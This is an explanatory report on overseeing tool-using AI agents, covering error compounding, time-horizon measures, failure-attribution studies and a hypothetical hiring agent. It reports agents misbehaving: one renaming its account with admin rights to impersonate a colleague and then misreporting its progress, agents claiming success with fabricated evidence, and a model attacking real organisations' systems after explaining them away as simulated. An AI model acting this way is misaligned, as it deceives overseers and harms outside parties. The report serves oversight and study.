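# Overseeing tool-using AI agents: error chains, audit records, prompt injection and the EU AI Act

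## What a tool-using agent is and what overseeing one involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. A tool is anything outside the AI model that the agent can call, such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a code interpreter (a program that runs code and returns the output). Most agents today are built around a large language model, the same kind of model used in chatbots. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications, often without anyone checking each action before it takes effect.

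Oversight is what people do to understand, approve, stop, correct or review an agent's actions. It involves estimating how often a chain of actions will go wrong, security work, a good deal of record-keeping and, in the European Union, legal duties under the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

The word "agent" has no legal definition, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, and people use it loosely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Systems have these traits to different degrees, and one that asks for confirmation before every action is still on the scale, at the low end for autonomy.

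### The agent loop

Coding agents such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw run on the same basic loop, as Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains. One pass through it goes roughly like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input. This input is the context: the instructions, the goal, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
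2. The model reads the context and produces text. When the next move is an action, the text contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the details it needs ("open the file for applicant 212").
3. The harness checks the call against whatever limits its developers have built in, and runs it.
4. The result goes into the context. It may be the contents of a file, a confirmation or an error message.
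5. The loop starts again. It ends when the model produces a final answer with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

A step is one action and its result. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. Research papers often call a run a trajectory or an episode.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on the database or the mailbox. This matters a lot for oversight because the harness can refuse a call no matter how the model arrived at it.

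It also means that the model has only its context and its training to work from. It has a record of the previous step only because the harness supplies that record again, and if the harness has shortened or dropped it, the model works without whatever was removed. Memory is what the system keeps outside the current context, such as notes in a file that the harness can fetch in a later step or run.

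*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Long context means the model can take in a lot of text at once, a long horizon means the task needs many actions, and long-term memory means the whole system keeps information from one step or session available at later ones. Each can occur without the others. A harness can get through a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, though it may lose an important detail, and a system with a very long context can still start every session with nothing from earlier ones. The distinction matters to an overseer because a mistake that exists only in the context usually ends with the run, while a mistake in memory can affect later runs.

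Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model and its prompting, and treat the harness as separate. They have good reason to separate them, because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. But most people use the word for the model, prompting and harness together. That wider sense is more useful for oversight because an organisation that buys in its model can rarely change the model but can often change the harness.

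### Where an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot's mistakes stay in text until a person acts on them. If a recruiter asks a chatbot for a rejection letter and the draft names the wrong applicant, the recruiter can notice the mistake before sending the letter. If the same model has an email account and an instruction to deal with the applicants, it sends the letter to the wrong person without the recruiter reviewing it first.

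What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user, but it can't send or delete anything. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated use from download counts for a subset of them. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since an agent may never call a downloaded tool, but a shift of that size probably reflects a real change in what people let agents do.

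The line between chatbot and agent products is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of turns (a user's request and the work that follows it) that called at least one external tool during one week of June 2026. The share was 60.3% in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and 21.9% in ChatGPT, which most people would call a chatbot. So a product's label is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs, and a list of its tools is a better one.

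### An illustration: the hiring agent

Suppose an employer has 500 applicants for a job, and a hiring agent handles each one in a separate run of eight steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Tool | Changes something outside the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the applicant's CV | Database | No |
| 2 | Parses the CV into dates, jobs and qualifications | Code interpreter | No |
| 3 | Looks up public pages about the applicant | Browser | No |
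| 4 | Fetches the requirements for the job | Database | No |
| 5 | Scores the applicant and records the score | Database | Yes: the score |
| 6 | Checks for free interview times | Calendar | No |
| 7 | Sets the applicant's status to "interview" or "rejected"; for an interview, the same call books the time | Database and calendar | Yes: the status |
| 8 | Sends the invitation or the rejection | Email account | Yes: the message |

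The whole job takes 4,000 steps, and 1,500 of them change something outside the agent. This invented agent resembles the recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues describe, which screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews through a calendar and draft emails. The invented agent also sends the emails.

Errors, records and hostile text are harder to manage in this agent than in a chatbot. If the agent misreads a date in step 2, the score, the status and the message can all be based on the wrong date, and the applicant may receive a rejection before anyone has seen the score. A chatbot's transcript is a nearly complete record of what it did, but reconstructing one of the agent's runs requires the tool calls, the CV and web pages as they were at the time, and the entries in the database, calendar and mailbox. The agent also reads documents from 500 strangers who each want a particular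 result, and any of them can plant instructions in a CV that the agent has the tools to carry out.

### How long agents work alone, and how many people use them

Eight steps might take a minute or two, and most stretches of agent work are about that short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns went from lasting at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

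Some companies now go much further. Monks, an agency owned by the advertising group S4 Capital, lets coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*.

These durations are easy to confuse with the often-quoted "time horizon" from the AI evaluation group METR, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a horizon of several hours doesn't necessarily work for several hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

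Use of agents is growing quickly but is still low outside large organisations. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, 17.3% of those with organisational accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

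Actions go unwatched partly because runs are long and partly because many people run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of Codex users on OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at the same time at some point in a single week of June. Few other workplaces use agents this heavily yet, but nobody can read every action of five agents as it happens, even if each run is short.

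### Oversight before, during and after an action

People can step in at three times, and what they can still achieve differs at each.

Overseers can set limits and require approval before an agent acts. A limit applies to every call without anyone being present. The hiring agent's email tool might accept only addresses from the applicant database, or the harness might end any run that goes past twelve steps. Approval means that a person agrees to one particular action, and it can come in the middle of a run. In Prakash's example, an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, and then places the order. Both can prevent harm outright. Limits take little effort once they are in place, but approvals take up attention, and a recruiter who wanted to approve every outside change by the hiring agent would face 1,500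 requests.

During a run, people or monitoring software can watch the agent and stop it. If the hiring agent suddenly went from rejecting half of the applicants to rejecting nine in ten, a monitor could halt it. That would be too late for applicants already rejected, but it would protect the rest.

Anthropic's data suggest that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action towards watching the agent work. By default, Claude Code users approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems plausible, but the rate alone doesn't show whether users interrupted the right turns or how many bad actions they missed.

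Human help during the run still matters on longer tasks. In the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research staff, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In the November instalment, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own in October, up from 13% in March. The need for help is shrinking, but an organisation that leaves such tasks unwatched should still expect most of them to fail.

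Monks has shifted most of its effort to before the agents run. Staff write detailed requirements, and the agents then test their code against these and review one another's work. Digiday reports that some of its clients want more control and have asked for a single registry of all their agents, where they can switch each one on or off and rate its output.

People can review a run afterwards by reading the record, checking a sample of decisions, answering complaints, and correcting the instructions or the harness before the next run. Review can cover far more runs than live watching can, since the reader chooses what to read and when. But it can only fix what can still be undone. A recruiter can correct a wrong score in the database, or a wrong status if the interviews haven't finished, but can't take back a rejection that has already been sent.

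On average, agents take few irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by outside customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. For the hiring agent, one step in eight is irreversible, so an employer who relied on the average would badly underestimate how much depends on the checks before the email goes out.

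## Estimating how errors add up over a chain of actions

An agent can make a mistake at any step, so long runs fail more often than short ones. The simplest estimate of the failure rate uses two numbers, the error rate per step (e) and the number of steps (n).

### The basic formula

Suppose that every step has the same error rate, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at any other, and that nothing repairs a mistake once the agent has made it. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, and the chance of getting all n steps right is:

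(1 − e)ⁿ

The hiring agent takes eight steps per applicant. With a hypothetical error rate of 1% per step, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. The other 7.7% of runs contain at least one error, or about 39 of the 500 applicants. At the same rate, a 69-step run has a 50% chance of being error-free, and a 100-step run has a 37% chance.

For short runs with low error rates, adding up the error rates of the steps gives nearly the same answer (8 × 1% = 8%). This also works when the steps have different error rates. If parsing the CV goes wrong 4% of the time and each of the other seven steps 0.5% of the time, the total is about 7.5%. More than half of that comes from parsing, so an employer with time to improve only one step should choose parsing.

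The formula also works backwards. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to find the longest task an agent can finish without error at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

At e = 1% and s = 50%, n is 69. Halving the error rate to 0.5% roughly doubles n to 139. On a test of single steps, the same improvement looks small, from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, and Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests therefore make progress seem slower than it is. But high reliability over a whole run requires a very low error rate per step. For 99% of the hiring agent's runs to be error-free, it could make a mistake in only about 0.13% of steps, or about one in 800.

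The formula counts every error equally. If the agent misreads a public web page in step 3 and the score doesn't depend on that page, the mistake doesn't affect the applicant. So 39 is an estimate of how many applicants have a mistake somewhere in their run, and the number who get the wrong letter could be much lower.

### Adding a check

Now suppose that a check follows each step, and that it catches and repairs a share c of the errors. The error rate that remains is e(1 − c), so the chance of an error-free run becomes:

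(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With c = 70%, the hiring agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.3% per step. About 97.6% of its runs are then error-free, and the number of applicants with an error drops from 39 to about 12. The gain is larger on long runs:

| Steps in the run | Error-free with no check | Error-free when a check repairs 70% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| 69 | 50% | 81% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |

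The value of c is hard to know because it depends on which errors occur. A check that compares dates might catch every job that ends before it starts but miss every case where the agent misunderstood what the job was. Any measured c is an average over the errors that occurred during the measurement, and a different mix of CVs would give a different value. The check also has to run while the mistake can still be repaired. Once the email has gone out in step 8, the check can only report the mistake.

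### Errors that many runs share

The figure of 39 assumes that errors occur independently for each applicant. Suppose instead that the harness fetches and interprets the job requirements once and passes the same version to every run. The chance of a misreading is still 1%, but a misreading such as "ten years of experience" instead of "two years" would affect all 500 applicants.

The average is still about 39 affected applicants per job. In 99 jobs out of 100, the agent reads the requirements correctly, and the seven remaining steps produce errors for about 34 applicants. In the other job, it misreads them, and all 500 applicants are affected. If errors were fully independent, however, the number affected would stay between roughly 27 and 51 in about 95% of jobs, and errors would essentially never affect all 500.

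There is a 90% chance that ten jobs in a row contain no misread requirement, so a record of ten jobs contains almost no information about the worst case. An employer who saw about 34 errors in each job could still easily conclude that the agent is slightly better than expected.

Fetching the requirements separately for each applicant helps less than it seems to, because the same model would read the same text under the same instructions all 500 times. If the wording is ambiguous, the model may well choose the same wrong reading each time. A check that uses the same model can misread the text in the same way, and c for that error is then close to zero, even if the check works well on average.

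### Whether real errors follow the formula

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple baseline to compare the data against. In the studies they survey, failures cluster at particular stages of a run, and some runs show warning signs before they fail. Neither would happen if every step had the same, independent chance of failing.

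Their most vivid example is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which the agent rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context was, so a lack of context space doesn't seem to explain them. Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. The evidence for the first claim comes largely from one simulated business and models that are now old. It's a good reason to look at the spread of an agent's results as well as the average, but it doesn't establish that every agent behaves this way.

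Song and Cai (2027, *World Model Science*) tested independence more directly in a paper due to appear at a conference in May 2027. They logged agents in seven settings, including customer service for a retailer and an airline, household tasks in a text simulation, and controlled puzzles. At each step, they worked out from the log what the agent was treating as true, such as how much of the task was done and which rules applied. They then scored the distance between the agent's view and the benchmark's record of the correct state. They counted each unbroken run of steps with a large distance as one cascade and measured its size as the total error over the run.

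In the retail tasks, Song and Cai observed more clustering and more large bursts than independent errors at the same average rate would have produced. A model in which the agent tends to stay right or wrong from one step to the next came closer to matching the data. In the puzzles, the largest cascade grew from 7 to 490 as the runs got longer. Some of that growth is automatic, because a cascade can't outlast its run, but this also means that short tests limit how bad a failure can look.

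The task's structure also mattered. When steps in the puzzles depended on only one layer of earlier results, small errors stayed small, with an average divergence of 0.12 on the paper's scale. With two or more layers, the average was about 1.9, although it stopped growing after roughly 7 to 11 steps. The hiring agent has several layers because the message depends on the status, the status on the score, and the score on the parsed CV.

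Song and Cai also found that agents kept taking valid actions after their picture of the task had gone wrong. They measured this by scoring each action as valid (1) or not (0) and subtracting the accuracy of the agent's picture, also between 0 and 1. In GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the gap reached 0.857 at intermediate conclusions, so the picture's average accuracy was at most 0.143. If the hiring agent sends a rejection to a real applicant at the right address based on someone else's score, the call is still valid, and a harness that checks only the form of each call would let it through.

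Two of their results suggest that early trouble doesn't always derail a run. In the household tasks, agents left incorrect states quickly rather than getting stuck in them as they did in Vending-Bench. In the retail tasks, early signs of trouble predicted later errors only weakly, scoring 0.616 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Task difficulty predicted them about as well. A monitor that relied on such signs would miss many failures and raise many false alarms.

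Error rates also don't transfer well between kinds of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot-style tasks. They lengthened the tasks by inserting steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks into one. Performance fell sharply with length on all four kinds of task, but the length at which it fell varied. Robot-style agents could break down after a few actions in sequence, while web agents coped with a similar number. A supplier's figure of "99% per step" on web tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do with a company's database.

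### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors might cluster because some tasks are harder than others. An agent's mistakes also stay in its context, where they could make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this effect from other causes of failure on long tasks.

The task was designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, even the best one in this test (Qwen3-32B) saw its chance of a perfect record fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 1% error rate, that would have taken 69 turns.

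Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the buildup of the model's own wrong answers in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate, from zero upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as Sinha and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which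 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, avoided this problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. That is encouraging, since most strong agents now use such models. But the test measured only whether the model made the latest addition correctly, so a model could pass while carrying a wrong total to the end. In the hiring agent, such a model might be no more likely to make a new mistake after misreading a CV, and still reject the applicant because of the first one.

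Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. Telling models to recheck their earlier total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. An employer who has the agent check its own work therefore can't assume that c will be near 70%. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, though this suits only tasks where older information no longer matters. The hiring agent gets some of the same benefit by handling each applicant in a separate run.

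To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in tasks more realistic than adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in an online shopping test and 48% in a household simulation. These are subjective readings of messy logs, so they are better evidence that the effect occurs outside controlled experiments than of how common it is.

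The experiment also tested how many additions reasoning models from 2025 could do in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. Steps that use real tools are harder than additions, so these figures are probably close to a best case for models of that generation.

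### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how agents perform on longer tasks is the 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time instead of steps. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

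To get an agent's horizon, METR first pays experts to do the tasks and records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time, and the 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

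For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, the 50% horizon was just under 12 hours. There is no equally solid figure for the strongest models since then. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, so it has few tasks that a very strong model is likely to fail. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is METR's latest attempt to measure stronger models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

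### Why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to unattended use

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and hardly anyone would accept that rate for unsupervised work such as managing a mailbox. An overseer needs to know how much shorter the tasks must be before the agent is reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The table compares this with the result of the basic formula, assuming a constant error rate per hour of human work.

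| Required success rate | Longest task if errors struck at a constant rate | Longest task on the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, and nobody has measured it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The extrapolation is also suspect because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. An overseer who swaps half-hour tasks for two-minute ones may gain very little reliability. The table is still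 right that a model with a 50% horizon of many hours can fail frequently on tasks of a few minutes.

The failures aren't spread evenly over tasks either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have helped only with the mixed third. This is another form of the shared-error problem, because an employer whose task is one the agent always fails can't rely on a success rate averaged over other people's tasks.

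METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can usually score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update is consistent with this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

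Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the horizons badly mislead people about real work. Naam cites usage data from OpenAI and Google, in which the tasks that agents can reliably finish are far shorter than METR-style extrapolations predict. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, which fits this argument because an older model had already reached a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite. Naam is right that an organisation should trust data from its own work over the chart, but "wrong" seems too strong, since METR itself warns against reading the horizon as a forecast for ordinary jobs.

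The exact time horizons are uncertain even within the benchmark. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Its main use to an overseer is as a warning that last year's error estimates are probably out of date.

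For oversight, the biggest limitation of a horizon is that it doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. An agent that fails by stopping with an error message has the same horizon as one that fails by rejecting 500 people, if both complete the same tasks.

### Measuring an agent's own error rate

An employer can estimate e by having someone check a random sample of the agent's steps, but confirming that the error rate is low requires a large sample. If a reviewer checks 300 steps and finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 correct steps in a row would occur about 5% of the time. For 99% of the hiring agent's runs to be error-free, the rate must be no higher than about 0.13%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that level, the reviewer would need to check about 2,400 steps and find no mistakes.

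These numbers hold only if the sampled errors are independent. All 500 applicants for one job share the same requirements, so they count as only one observation of whether the agent misreads requirements. Ruling out a 1% rate of that error would take about 300 different jobs. Few employers have that many, and it takes much less work for a recruiter to read the agent's interpretation of the requirements before it starts on the first applicant.

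## Finding where mistakes enter a run and stopping them from spreading

A cascading error is a mistake that later steps or other agents take as true and build on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes one from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had copied nothing.

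A per-step error rate would show only a few mistakes in that run's 98 actions. To prevent similar failures, an overseer needs to know where the false belief started and which check could have removed it.

### How early mistakes enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the mistake that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public set of failed runs with human labels. A separate instance of the AI model Claude read the whole log of each run and recorded the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. The study has no figures for how often human annotators would agree with Claude, but the researchers compared its answers with the Who&When labels, which mark the step whose correction would have saved the run. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs.

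In the Who&When runs, the first mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the mistake earlier than the human labelers did. Usually the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent merely acted on it at the step the humans had marked.

The evidence for coding agents is better checked. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs from seven models in three harnesses, of which 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. Their agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The median failed run had 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the mistake that decided the outcome had occurred by step 7, but the first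 visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

There was often little time to step in. The median gap between the decisive mistake and the point after which the agent never recovered was one step, and 39% of the mistakes left no gap. Even after that point, a person or a better agent might have rescued some of the runs.

Both studies rely on someone reading a log and judging which step mattered. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead continued 47 coding runs from intermediate points and measured how often the agent could still succeed. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. Although the three studies define the key step differently, they all place it in the first third of a typical failed run, so failures probably do start early.

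In the invented hiring agent's eight-step run, the 18% mark falls in step 2, where the agent parses the CV. Medians from other tasks are only a rough guide, but if the employer checks the run only once, just before the email goes out in step 8, a parsing mistake can spread through the five steps in between.

### What the first mistake usually is

Wang, Wen and colleagues classed 42% of the first mistakes as wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent stated a fact it had never obtained or claimed a check it had never carried out, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. They say these categories were the hardest part of the annotation, and they expect a human check to change some of the labels.

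Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result with human-checked labels. In 57.9% of failed runs, the decisive mistake involved information that the agent had available but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%. The most common single cause was a false premise (30.7%), where the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't verified.

In one example, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the model treated the lack of an error as success. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake, when the model tried to save the finished work to the project.

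The mix of mistakes also changes with the length of the task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted failures into seven overlapping categories and found that planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became dominant as tasks got longer. An AI judge assigned the labels, and on a test set of 40 runs it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.84). The annotators agreed less well with one another (0.61), so the boundaries between categories are somewhat loose. The shift toward planning and memory failures suggests that a short trial of an agent will underestimate how often it loses track of its instructions on longer tasks.

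### Evidence that agents didn't use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%) that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

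Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the false belief, and only four removed part of it. In one system, Magentic-One, a coordinating agent often noticed that the other agents were stuck in a loop and had them try something else. But it didn't correct the false belief behind the loop, and a similar loop followed.

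These figures overstate how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample includes only failed runs. An agent that noticed the evidence and corrected itself would usually have succeeded, and its run would then have been left out.

Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found visible error signals at about the same rate in both (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The failed runs may have involved harder tasks with more confusing signals, so the gap doesn't prove that responding caused the success. Still, the results suggest that repairing mistakes is at least as important as avoiding them.

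Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with a small model that adds recovery to the basic formula for compounding errors. In their example, which uses made-up inputs, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up a mistake at each step, and a run with a mistake has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Without repair, only about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. Adding a 25% chance per step that a run with a mistake returns to a clean state, with the other rates unchanged, raises that share to about 60%.

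An agent's own report is least reliable once repair has failed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no return. An employer should check the database and the mailbox before accepting the hiring agent's report of "all applicants processed".

### Final answers that no agent produced

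Some of the wrong answers in Who&When came from the harness. Wang, Wen and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs in which the model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unacceptable, rejected a request from the coordinating agent. The agents stopped, and the harness then printed a "final answer" that none of them had written.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. The search didn't rely on Claude's annotations. Of the 26 runs that crashed, 25 ended with an answer from the harness. In 21 of those 25, human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but improving them wouldn't have stopped the filter from ending the run.

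When a model call fails, the harness should record the failure and mark the run as incomplete, which is ordinary software work. If a hiring harness instead filled in "rejected" whenever the model returned nothing, it would reject applicants because of a technical fault.

### How models explained away signs that systems were real

The most detailed account of models keeping a belief despite contrary evidence is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information in a practice computer system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the instructions didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise. The models reached real organisations' systems and took harmful actions against them.

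In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognised that the practice system was a simulation, but it kept treating its surroundings as simulated after it reached the real internet. It wrote at one point that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if so, going ahead would be a real attack and not acceptable. In its next action it convinced itself that the site was simulated after all. According to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it did so because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. It then interpreted new evidence to fit this belief. When real companies' security scanners reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

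To measure this, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real at about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model had been told that there was no internet access, which was evidence against a real system, and the copies hadn't. But the model never systematically tested whether the system was real, and that initial instruction was a poor reason to dismiss hundreds of contrary observations.

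Anthropic also paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By action 250, out of almost 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it later dropped to nearly zero. It jumped back to around 40% after the harness shortened the context for the second time. This suggests that the belief depended partly on the record the model had built up, although the first shortening had no such effect.

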